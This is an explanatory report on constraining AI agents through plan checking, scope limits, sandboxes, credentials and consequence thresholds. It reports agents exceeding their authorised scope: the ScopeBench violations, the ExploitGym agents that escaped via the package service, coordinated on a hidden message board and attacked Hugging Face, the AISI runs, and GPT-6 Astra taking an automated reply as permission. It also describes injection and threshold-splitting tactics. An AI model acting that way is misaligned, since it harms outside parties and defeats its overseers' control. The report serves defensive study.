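Better planning would not remove every drawback of CaMeL. It has trouble when a user wants the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email, because it prevents untrusted text from adding steps to the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that even the restricted version of Python used for the plans has features that make the plans hard to analyse in advance.

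The labels also have to be right. *Agenra* describes a gate that takes earlier calls into account. The gate relies on the application to classify sources correctly, and *Agenra* warns that a trusted search tool can still return text an attacker wrote. A label based only on the tool's name would then mark the attacker's text as trusted.

Two other systems apply similar ideas to chains of tools. In *ChainCaps*, the authority attached to data can shrink as the data passes from tool to tool, but it can never grow. The system sits between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither has to change. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes merging the separate policies of an agent's tools into one set of controls for the session. Both make it harder to evade restrictions on data by passing it through a series of permitted calls. But restrictions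 can build up during a long task. If an agent mixes one confidential figure into a report of public statistics, the whole report may become confidential, and a person may have to decide whether the agent can send it.

### Conditions on the order of steps

Some rules concern the order of actions and have little to do with data. A security team might want its agent to request approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, and to close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL has no natural way to express such rules, because it checks each call when the agent makes it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the agent starts.

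CaMeLoT first turns the plan into a map of all the sequences it could produce, including both outcomes of every "if". It then uses a model checker, a program that examines every route through such a map, to test each rule. The rule about approval looks like this:

AG(disconnect ⇒ approval requested)

"AG" means "at every point on every route", so the rule requires that whenever the agent disconnects a computer, it has already requested approval. If the checker finds a route that breaks the rule, it returns that route, and the model that wrote the plan can try to repair the plan. The agent has not yet called any tool at this stage, so there is nothing to undo.

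Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security team and an unsafe plan to break each one. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can enforce more kinds of rules than CaMeL. It doesn't show how often agents would break these rules in practice.

Checking a plan in advance requires a complete plan, but an agent like Codex decides on each step after seeing the result of the last one. Some facts are also unknown until the agent runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file. Partly for this reason, CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies that Nikolaou and colleagues tried to copy. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, so it may reject safe plans.

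Rules about order can block legitimate work too. In Doron Shavit's study, they nearly doubled the share of ordinary tasks with a blocked call, but those rules were based on a model's prediction of the correct sequence for each task. A few rules about dangerous combinations, written by people who know the work, would probably block less legitimate work.

Someone still has to anticipate the dangerous combinations. *ToolGuardian* correctly classified all 20 of its test scenarios when its policies covered combinations of tools, but misclassified some when those rules were removed. It leaves longer chains, with delayed or indirect effects, to future work. *Agenra* acknowledges that its gate cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves, for one class of policy, that even a complete set of rules for one run can miss violations that appear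 only when several compliant runs are taken together.

### The cloud bill without a delete tool

Suppose the company in the cloud-bill example removes both the delete tool and the command line from its list. The agent can still read the bill, describe storage volumes and manage retention schedules, which set how long the provider keeps files. These actions all look routine and harmless.

The agent makes two permitted changes. It puts the 60 unattached volumes on a schedule that keeps files indefinitely, then changes the schedule to keep files for only one day. The first change alone would erase nothing, and neither would the second if no volumes were on the schedule. After both changes, the provider's nightly clean-up erases every file more than a day old, removes the empty volumes and stops charging for them. The company meets its savings target but loses the only copies of three sets of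 records, even though the log contains no delete call.

Banning the agent from writing its own tools would not have helped, because the company supplied both tools that made the changes. Tracking the flow of data would not have helped much either, since the agent did not send the records anywhere or follow instructions from an untrusted source.

A rule about the order of steps could have stopped the agent from shortening a schedule that already had volumes on it. But the agent could get the same result by shortening the empty schedule first and then adding the volumes, so the company would need another rule for that order. Instead of listing actions, the company could limit what the agent may affect by forbidding any change that causes those volumes to lose data, whichever tools the agent uses.

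## Scope limits: what an agent may touch, for whom and for how long

A ban on losing data from the company's production volumes is an example of a scope limit. A full scope limit specifies four things: which systems and data the agent may affect, which people and organisations it may affect, during what period it may act, and for what purpose.

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay its outstanding invoices. The scope limit might look like this:

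| Dimension | Limit | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The invoice folder and one bank account | Credentials and network rules |
| People and organisations | Suppliers with an unpaid invoice | A list of permitted recipients |
| Duration | Until 6 p.m. on Friday | A credential that expires then |
| Purpose | Paying what the company owes | Mostly somebody's judgement of each act |

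An action must stay within all four limits. Paying a genuine supplier on Saturday breaks the limit on duration. Reading the invoices on Friday to work out which supplier is short of cash breaks the limit on purpose, even though the agent opens the same files for its real task. Purpose is the hardest limit to enforce because a gate that checks only the call to open a file cannot distinguish between these two uses.

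An agent's granted reach is everything its access lets it affect, and its authorised scope is what it is allowed to affect. If the reach doesn't cover the whole scope, the agent cannot finish its task and somebody notices, but access beyond the scope causes no visible problem until the agent uses it. A security team can shrink the reach with isolation and credentials, and can test whether it has succeeded. The scope requires somebody's interpretation, because an instruction to cut the bill by 20% does not settle whether the agent may touch production.

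The benchmark *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing each task's instruction with a separate contract that records the user's true intent and the actions that would violate it. If the agent asks a question, a model playing the user answers from the contract. If the agent proposes something only partly in scope, the simulated user must explicitly refuse the out-of-scope part, so that a friendly reply doesn't imply consent to the whole proposal. Real users rarely have such a contract.

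### Isolated environments and network limits

An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a computer, usually a virtual one, that an agent can use freely but has few connections to anything else. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the kind the company used to test models until July 2026. Each run had its own container, a separate space with a command line, a browser and a program for installing software. OpenAI set the network boundary separately, so one run could have limited web access and another none. Agents installed software through an internal package service called Artifactory instead of contacting public libraries. If a task needed the web, a cache could supply pages under central controls.

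Isolation suits agents that write their own tools. Any script the agent writes has the same network access as the container it runs in, so nobody has to read the script to know which systems it can contact. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) makes the broader point that it is difficult to constrain everything an agent might do, but easier to constrain its access to resources.

But an agent's reach includes whatever it can get other systems to do. If a container can contact only a package service, and the package service can contact the internet, a flaw in that service may be enough to give the agent internet access. To know the agent's granted reach, a deployer has to trace the connections of every service the agent can use and find every credential it could pick up along the way. The deployer can cut these connections, but doing so often hinders the work. OpenAI, for example, allowed some access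 because certain tasks needed browsing or software packages.

### Credentials that expire and permissions that shrink

A credential can limit which actions an agent may take and on which resources. In the experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers first listed the permitted actions and resources for each task. The agent sent a signed token, a kind of digital pass, with each request. The service checked that the token was valid, then whether it covered that action on that resource. If not, the service refused the request, and the agent could try to recover. The model could not write or expand the list.

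The experiment compared four arrangements:

- A broad token named the task and had an expiry time, but put no limit on actions or resources.
- A scoped token added those limits.
- A key-bound token also required proof that the sender held a private key, so a thief could not use the token alone.
- In the last arrangement, a separate policy program made the decision, and the service refused the request if no valid decision came back.

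The broad token shows why a short life is not enough. An agent with a credential for everything can do a great deal in one hour. Binding the token to a key protects against theft, and the key-bound version passed all eight of its checks, including one with a stolen token. But key binding adds no protection against an agent that oversteps on its own, because the agent holds the key.

A credential can also expire on use. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that issues a credential for one transaction, after reserving the amount against a per-transaction limit and a total limit. The protocol reserves the amount in a single step, so two agents sharing a budget cannot both spend the last $100.

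These limits work best when a service can identify an agent as an agent. Agents now often impersonate their users, for example by operating a browser where the user is logged in. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated authority and the agent that acts. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) says an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for specific actions. The user creates a digital authorisation for a particular agent to use a particular service, and the service checks it, much as people already authorise a calendar app to read their calendar. This authorisation does not settle whether the agent's acts legally bind the user.

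An agent may pass part of its task to another agent. Under the rule that *Overlaying Governance* calls attenuation, the second agent can receive only a subset of the first agent's permissions. If A₁ is the set of permissions the user gives the first agent, and each agent delegates to the next, then:

A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ …

For example, an agent that may read every supplier's file until Friday can let another agent read one supplier's file until Thursday. It cannot grant access that lasts until Saturday, or any access to the payroll. No agent receives more access than the user gave the first one, however long the chain of agents gets.

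The rule works only if we can tell which of two permissions is narrower. This is easy for dates and nested folders, but harder for purposes such as "customer service" and "keeping customers informed". *Overlaying Governance* leaves each field to work out a general way of ranking meanings from broad to narrow. The rule also covers only permissions that agents pass on officially, so two agents with different permissions can still pool what they know if they find another way to communicate.

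A user may also grant too much at the start. *Agenra* therefore requires every effect to satisfy both the user's list of permissions and a separate list of limits set by the application. If the user permits two emails and the application permits one, the gate rejects the second. An email to two recipients counts as two emails, so the agent cannot avoid the limit by adding recipients.

### Deriving the scope from the task

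All these mechanisms enforce whatever scope somebody has written, but few users will write one for every task. A language model could write the scope, as in Progent, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that this is circular because the model that needs limits would also be writing them. A manipulated prompt could then give the agent more authority than the user intended.

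It suggests three ways to reduce the problem. The system could show the user a readable scope to approve, narrow or reject, but this takes the user's time. It could use pre-approved scopes for common types of task, but these would fit unusual tasks badly. Or researchers could develop formal rules for translating ordinary language into permissions, though this would need advances in both language understanding and policy theory. None of these has a formal guarantee yet.

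Another approach is to fix the scope before the agent starts work. In *TraceGrant* (2026), the system turns the user's request into a contract that later data can fill in but cannot widen. If the user asks the agent to send a certain report, the contract can leave the recipient's address open for the agent to look up within set bounds. A document the agent reads may supply the address, but it cannot substitute another file or add a second recipient. The system treats the task as complete only after verifying that the report was sent.

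Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, define a task contract with four parts:

K = (O, S, R, T)

The contract (K) specifies the objective (O), the permitted scope and operations (S), the authorised resources or recipients (R), and the required answer or end condition (T). It comes from the user and the deployer. Everything the agent reads while working, such as emails and web pages, is external material (G). An action is admissible if the contract permits its operation and target, and if either the contract or the external material supports its other details.

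In one example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice gives the amount but also contains an instruction to pay account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, because external material can supply values, but not the recipient, because the user named account B.

PROVISO is a small neural network that sits between the agent and its tools. It learns from examples with known outcomes instead of applying this definition as a rule. It labels each piece of text by source, then compares the agent's proposed action with an alternative, which may be a refusal or another plan. It picks the option with the higher estimated value, after adjusting for how cautious the deployer wants it to be. The contract therefore guides what the network learns, but nothing guarantees that the network's choices will comply with it in a new case.

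Yan and colleagues tested PROVISO on four tasks. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if a detector catches most of the bad items and raises few false alarms.

| Task | Measure | PROVISO | Best rival on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious add-ons | F1 | 85.8 | 72.0 |
| Refusing harmful requests | Harm and risk score (lower is better) | 0.00 | 2.65 |
| Blocking unsafe tool calls | F1 | 99.1 | 92.1 |
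| Resisting prompt injection | Tasks completed under attack | 85.4% | 83.4% |

PROVISO did this without blocking much legitimate work. It completed all 80 harmless tasks in the test of harmful requests, while the alternative with the next-lowest harm score completed 35. In the test of tool calls, it missed one unsafe call and blocked five harmless ones. Prompt injection attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time, compared with 3.46% for SecAlign, the alternative that completed the most tasks under attack.

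These results are strong but narrow. Yan and colleagues trained PROVISO separately for each benchmark on labelled examples, and did not test whether one trained version works elsewhere or how PROVISO handles attacks designed to fool it. In the prompt-injection test, PROVISO could try both plans in a copy of the environment before choosing, which many live systems don't allow. Three of the four tests involve a malicious add-on, request or planted text, so those three give little evidence about an agent that oversteps while pursuing a legitimate task.

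### Overstepping without an attacker

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measures that kind of overstepping directly. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent checks the security of a simulated website for a client and tries to retrieve a hidden code, which it can get only by doing something the client has forbidden. In one task, the client wants to know whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a restricted ticket, and tells the agent not to change who owns any ticket. The agent can read the ticket only by making itself the owner, so it should stop and report that normal access doesn't work.

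Eight models attempted the tasks, with and without the client's limits. With the limits, they crossed the boundary in 558 of 1,440 runs (39%). Trinity Large Thinking stayed in scope most often, in 86.7% of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 least often, in 34.4%. Capability did not explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of the unrestricted tasks than Sonnet (81.1% versus 71.1%) and also stayed in scope about twice as often (70.0%). Trinity solved only 12.2% of the unrestricted tasks, so it may have stayed in scope in some runs only because it was unable to cross the boundary.

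Stating the limits in a formal brief with rules of engagement, rather than in a casual message, did not significantly change the overall rate of violations. In 46 runs, the agent obtained the code by a forbidden act but did not submit it, so a deployer who looked only at the results would have counted these runs as clean.

The rates are higher than a deployer should expect in ordinary work, where an agent can usually reach its goal without breaking a rule. They are also inflated because the model that identified most of the violations was too strict. An expert reviewed 50 runs that it had flagged and found real violations in 36. Correcting for this raises the scores to between 38.1% and 95.6%, but most of the models tested still crossed the boundary in more than a quarter of their runs.

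### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents left their authorised scope in a real incident, not a simulated one. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent tries to retrieve a code by exploiting a flaw in a given program. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each agent was meant to work alone in its sandbox, without internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on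 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet from its sandbox, but the agent got there through previously unknown flaws in the package service that the sandbox connected to. Agents also used this service, which many of them could reach, as a message board. OpenAI had already taken the service offline and rebuilt it in early July after agents compromised it, but had not understood the wider significance of the message board.

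Many of the agents understood their authorised scope correctly. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Others refused, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent as calling the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Better instructions would have done little to stop the agents that understood the boundary and crossed it.

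Hard or impossible tasks made the problem worse. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. It has also added network controls meant to stop one compromised service from giving access on its own to the internet or other internal networks.

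The incident doesn't show how often a customer's agent would do this. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that the reduced safeguards mattered a great deal. Even so, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

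### 122 runs with the internet on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a different problem the same month, because it had granted the excess reach on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had permission to attack only certain simulated networks. AISI had given them live internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

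In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not all independent failures.

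All 19 actions were outside the agents' authorised scope but within the access they had been given. No agent escaped from the sandbox or tried to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also exceeded their scope in runs with correct instructions. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding finer network controls.

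Evaluators elsewhere also misjudged what their agents could reach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests. A misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

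AISI then looked for similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before its public release, using a simulation with no live systems. The model again ran without its cyber filters. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

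GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A deployer can avoid this by setting the gate to treat anything other than a clear yes as a refusal.

The test's main weakness, as Help Net Security reports, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. OpenAI also says GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, take excessive access or get around controls in realistic browsing and office work. Both findings could be true, because a model may behave better in ordinary work and worse when it has a difficult hacking task and no filters. A deployer therefore needs results from conditions like its own.

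In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI therefore treated scope as a reason to hold back a model, though outsiders cannot compare its tests with AISI's.

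By December, the question was how strong the isolation itself needs to be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The agents were told to break into it, so they did not exceed their scope. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections, so the result does not show that these models can break into any well-defended company.

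Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI also misconfigured the network, which initially gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The internet was off throughout, so the error did no damage outside the test. But if specialists in testing dangerous models can misjudge what an agent can access, an ordinary company should test the boundary from inside the sandbox before relying on it.

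### The cloud bill with access to one project

In the cloud-bill example, the company can replace the agent's credential with one that covers only the test project and expires at the end of the day. The agent can then delete the 48 unattached volumes in that project, which saves 48 × $40 = $1,920 a month, or 16% of the bill.

The agent cannot delete the 12 production volumes, including the two that hold the only copies of records, with the delete tool, a typed command or a script of its own. A retention schedule in the test project might also control production volumes, so the provider has to check that the credential covers every volume a change to the schedule would affect, as well as the schedule itself.

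The third irreplaceable volume is in the test project. The agent deletes it without breaking its scope limit, and the company loses records that would cost $200,000 to recreate. The agent's credential allows the deletion, although the manager who set the task never meant to authorise it.

The agent is also $480 short of its target and can't make up the difference by deleting unattached volumes it has access to. In the tests and incidents of 2026, agents that were stuck like this looked for other ways to reach their goals. The company should tell the agent that it may stop at a smaller saving and report why. It might also limit how many volumes the agent can delete before someone checks, since the credential lets it delete all 48 at once.

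## Consequence thresholds: limiting how much an agent may change

A limit on how many volumes the agent may delete before someone checks is one example of a consequence threshold. To set such a threshold, the deployer has to choose what to measure:

| Quantity | Rule | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| One action | x ≤ L | The size of the proposed effect, x |
| Running total | T + x ≤ B | x, and the total so far, T |
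| Expected loss | p × h ≤ E | The probability of harm, p, and its cost, h |
| Harm measured afterwards | Stop once H > M | A measurement of the harm so far, H |

The deployer sets the ceilings L, B, E and M.

A limit on one action is easy to apply when the call includes the size of its effect, as a payment does, but many calls don't. A command to delete every file older than 90 days might remove three files or three million, so the gate has to count the matching files first, or refuse any call whose effect it cannot measure.

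A running total needs a record that persists across calls and covers every way the agent can produce the same effect. If the agent can pay by card or by bank transfer and the gate counts only card payments, the total will be too low. The deployer also has to decide when the total resets to zero.

An expected-loss limit needs estimates of the probability and cost of harm, which the call doesn't contain. The probability might come from past accidents or an inspection, and the cost from whoever owns the data. If the agent supplies the estimates, a mistaken or manipulated agent can get an action approved by reporting a low probability. Multiplying the two numbers also hides how bad the worst case is. A certain loss of $10,000 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 million have the same expected loss, so a company that could not survive the second would want a separate limit on the cost, h.

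Measuring harm after an agent acts requires no prediction. A gate might stop the agent once customer complaints or failed transactions pass a certain number. But some harm has to happen first, so this kind of limit can only keep a mistake from getting bigger.

### The cloud bill under each limit

Suppose the agent still has its original credential, which reaches all 60 unattached volumes, and deletes them in random order. The company sets a limit of $500 per action, measured by the change in the monthly bill. Each deletion changes the bill by $40, so the limit allows all 60, including the three irreplaceable ones. It would block a single command that deleted all 60, because that would change the bill by $2,400.

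The company then adds a running total of $1,000 a day. The agent has to stop after 25 deletions, since 25 × $40 = $1,000. All three irreplaceable volumes survive only if they are among the 35 that remain, so the chance that the company has lost at least one is:

1 − (35 × 34 × 33) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.81

With a much lower ceiling of $80 a day, the agent could delete only two volumes, but the chance of losing irreplaceable records on the first day would still be almost 10%.

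Both limits fail because they measure how much the agent cuts from the bill, which is what the company asked for, instead of the damage it might do. Three of the 60 volumes hold the only copy of something, so deleting one at random has a 5% chance of costing $200,000, an expected loss of $10,000. The deletion saves $40 a month, so the savings would take more than 20 years to cover that loss. Any sensible limit on expected loss would block even the first deletion.

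It would also block the 57 harmless ones, and the company would need to know about the three bad volumes to arrive at 5%. It would be better to have a person or a program check each volume for records that exist nowhere else. The expected loss then falls to zero for 57 volumes and rises to $200,000 for the other three. The agent can delete the 57 and save $2,280 a month, or 19% of the bill, and this benefit depends much more on the inspection than on the exact ceiling.

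Measuring harm afterwards would do little here. The company would probably discover the loss only when somebody needed the records, perhaps months later.

### Spending limits for agents that shop

Money is easier to count than lost records, and payment schemes for agents already limit both single payments and total spending. Google announced one such scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, its development continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

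Under AP2, a user who won't be present to approve a purchase first signs an "open mandate", a digital authorisation that sets the limits. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed mandate" for that one purchase. The credential provider releases the payment details only after checking the closed mandate against the open one. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to do this check, even at a company that uses a language model to communicate with the agent.

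AP2's *Payment Mandate* contains the amount limits. One sets a maximum, and optionally a minimum, for each payment, and another sets a total budget for a mandate the agent may use repeatedly. The verifier adds the requested amount to what the agent has already spent under that mandate, and approves the payment only if the sum is within the budget. The specification's examples allow up to 12 monthly payments and a total of $1,000, so an agent that paid $100 a month would have to stop after ten payments.

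The specification also shows how confusion over units can undermine a threshold. It defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives the maximum as 100.50. A complete sample further down uses 20000 to set a $200 limit for a $199 purchase. Software that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend up to $20,000.

Protection against double spending also depends partly on the agent. AP2 forbids a shopping agent to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one, because otherwise it could approve several purchases on one authorisation. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a credential provider should keep its own record of used mandates rather than rely on the agent to follow this rule.

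Amount limits don't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing at an acceptable price. AP2 deals with this through scope limits, which can name the permitted sellers and acceptable items.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock markets had automated systems that could do expensive damage long before AI agents existed. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It applies to brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange or let their customers do so. These brokers must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear to be mistakes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies the thresholds "in the aggregate" to each customer and to the broker itself, with finer limits for sectors or individual securities where appropriate. The broker must have direct and exclusive control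 over these safeguards, so that customers cannot loosen the limits on their own trading.

The best-known failure under this rule came on August 1, 2012, after Knight Capital, a US broker, incorrectly installed new code on the system that routed its share orders. According to the SEC's order, the system sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. This resulted in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with a net long position (more bought than sold) of about $3.5 billion in 80 of those stocks. It lost over $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty.

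The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have allowed most of them, even though their running total was dangerous. Knight had firm-wide capital thresholds, but the SEC found that its financial controls could not prevent orders that exceeded them. Knight had also failed to link the account that received the trades to automated controls on the firm's exposure. Its staff might have caught the fault earlier, because the system sent 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, so staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

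The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. A gate could apply a similar check to an agent without estimating harm. If a user asks for corrections to 212 customer records and the agent is about to change its ten-thousandth, the count alone shows that something has gone wrong.

Some brokers still fall short of the rule, even though they have had many years to adapt. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, continues to find firms without reasonable order limits or preset capital thresholds, according to *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 review.

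### Small parts, many agents and late effects

An agent can get around a limit on single actions by splitting a large action into smaller ones. If it may spend up to $500 at a time, it can make a $2,000 purchase in four payments. It might do this without intending to evade the limit, because smaller payments are an obvious thing to try after a refusal that mentions the amount.

A running total stops this until it resets. Under the $1,000 daily total in the cloud-bill example, the agent can delete 25 volumes on the first day, 25 on the second and the last ten on the third. If the total resets at midnight, it can delete 50 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. A rolling total, which always covers the previous 24 hours, prevents the burst around midnight but not the deletions spread over three days. For damage that lasts, the company might prefer a total for the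 whole task that never resets.

Several agents can also share the work. If each agent has its own limit of $1,000 a day, three of them can delete all 60 volumes on the first day without exceeding their limits. FINRA's *Market Access Controls*, from 2017, describes two ways brokers handle the equivalent problem. A broker can set the limit for each account or system low enough that the limits add up to a reasonable total, or it can add up exposure across accounts and systems before each trade.

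Small separate limits are simpler, because the gates don't have to communicate. But they waste capacity when one agent needs more than its share and another needs nothing. A common total avoids this, but every gate has to consult the same record, and an amount has to be reserved there before the agent spends it, as in the protocol that *Provable Authority* describes. FINRA also mentions well-defined procedures for changing a threshold, during the day or permanently. These matter for agents too, because a threshold doesn't effectively limit an agent that can raise it itself.

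Delayed effects are harder to count. When the agent shortened the retention schedule in the earlier version of the example, the immediate change was zero dollars and zero files, but the provider erased the records that night. To count that loss, a gate would have had to predict the schedule's later effect. Some delayed effects are easy to calculate. If an agent signs up for a service that costs $40 a month with a one-year minimum, the gate should count $480 at once. Others, such as the number of customers who will cancel after a badly worded email, depend on what people do next, and the gate can only estimate them roughly.

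An agent can also stay under a threshold by shifting an effect to a quantity nobody counts. A spending limit doesn't restrict promises, so an agent that can't afford a discount this month might promise a customer one for next year. Somebody has to review the list of counted quantities whenever the agent gets a new tool.

### Keeping a record of risk between runs

Many agents now work in a loop. A person gives one goal, and the agent finds work, does it, saves notes and starts again without supervision. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, point out that the usual defences discard all their information about risk at the end of each run, while an attacker's progress can persist in the agent's saved notes. They calculate that if failures were independent, a defence that works 95% of the time would have a just over 50% chance of failing at least once in 14 runs. They acknowledge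 that failures often aren't independent, because a fixed rule blocks the same attack every time.

Their system, LoopHarness, sits outside the agent's other defences and carries a risk score from each run to the next:

Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γᵢ Ξᵢ₋₁)

Here Ξᵢ is the retained risk after run i, rᵢ is the strongest evidence of an attack in that run, and γᵢ controls how fast old evidence fades. Normally γᵢ is below 1, but it becomes 1 permanently once the agent's work breaks one of a set of fixed rules, for example if somebody tampers with its saved notes or resubmits rejected work without fresh authorisation. After that, Ξᵢ can never fall. High-impact actions don't raise Ξᵢ by themselves, since the user may have wanted them, as when the agent deletes a file.

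Suppose the agent may perform a certain risky task only when the score is below 0.5. An attack raises the score to 0.8, and γ is 0.7. After one quiet run the score is 0.56, so the gate stays closed. After two it is 0.39, and the attacker can proceed. Wu and colleagues tested this case with three ways of updating the score, on 200 simulated attacks for each waiting time:

| Update rule | Attacks that succeeded after 1 quiet run | After 2 | After 4 |
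|---|---|---|---|
| Forget after each run | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Fade | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Never fade | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LoopHarness also has a consequence threshold. It counts irreversible actions that its rules reject as unauthorised, or that occur together with evidence of an attack, and stops the agent when the count reaches a budget B. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is at most:

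B + m − 1 + m/δ

In this formula, m is the most irreversible actions the agent can take in one run, and δ is the lowest chance that a separate checker catches a run containing an unauthorised action the rules miss. The first part, B + m − 1, covers actions the rules can recognise. The count may be B − 1 at one check, and the agent can take up to m more actions before the next. The second part covers actions the rules miss. The checker catches a run containing such actions after at most 1/δ of these runs on average, and each run can include up to m irreversible actions. If B is 3, m is 2 and δ is 0.5, the bound is 8, however many times the agent runs.

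The proof makes three assumptions. Every irreversible action must pass through one gate that counts it, with at most m per run. The checker must have some minimum chance δ of detecting any attack, even if the attacker adapts. Nothing, including a restart, may lower the count. The second assumption is the most doubtful. When Wu and colleagues varied the attacks to test the defences, the system's lowest response rate to attempted attacks was 50.8%, although none of these attacks achieved its goal. They note that this rate does not directly measure δ, and a limited set of attacks can't establish a minimum for all attacks.

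In the main test of 1,000 attack episodes built from 200 tasks, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% under the other arrangements. The agent still completed 96.9% of the target tasks when there was no attack. The gap looks larger than a deployer should expect in practice, because Wu and colleagues aimed each type of attack at a rule that one part of LoopHarness enforces. On another set of attacks, which left more evidence within a single run, the usual defences let through only 6.2% over ten runs and no more over twenty, while LoopHarness let through none. The main results also come from one choice of models and one run of the experiment.

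Never lowering the score also causes problems, because LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing it after a person has investigated. When an attacker only triggered the permanent setting, the agent did not complete all its legitimate work in any episode. Wu and colleagues suggest an authenticated way to clear specific risks, which would help as long as somebody is available to do it.

LoopHarness would not protect the records in the cloud-bill example. If the company has authorised the agent to delete unattached volumes and nobody is attacking the agent, no deletion counts towards B. Wu and colleagues accept that their rules can't recognise actions that the operator never intended but that fall within the declared scope.

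### Scoring side effects without a list of harms

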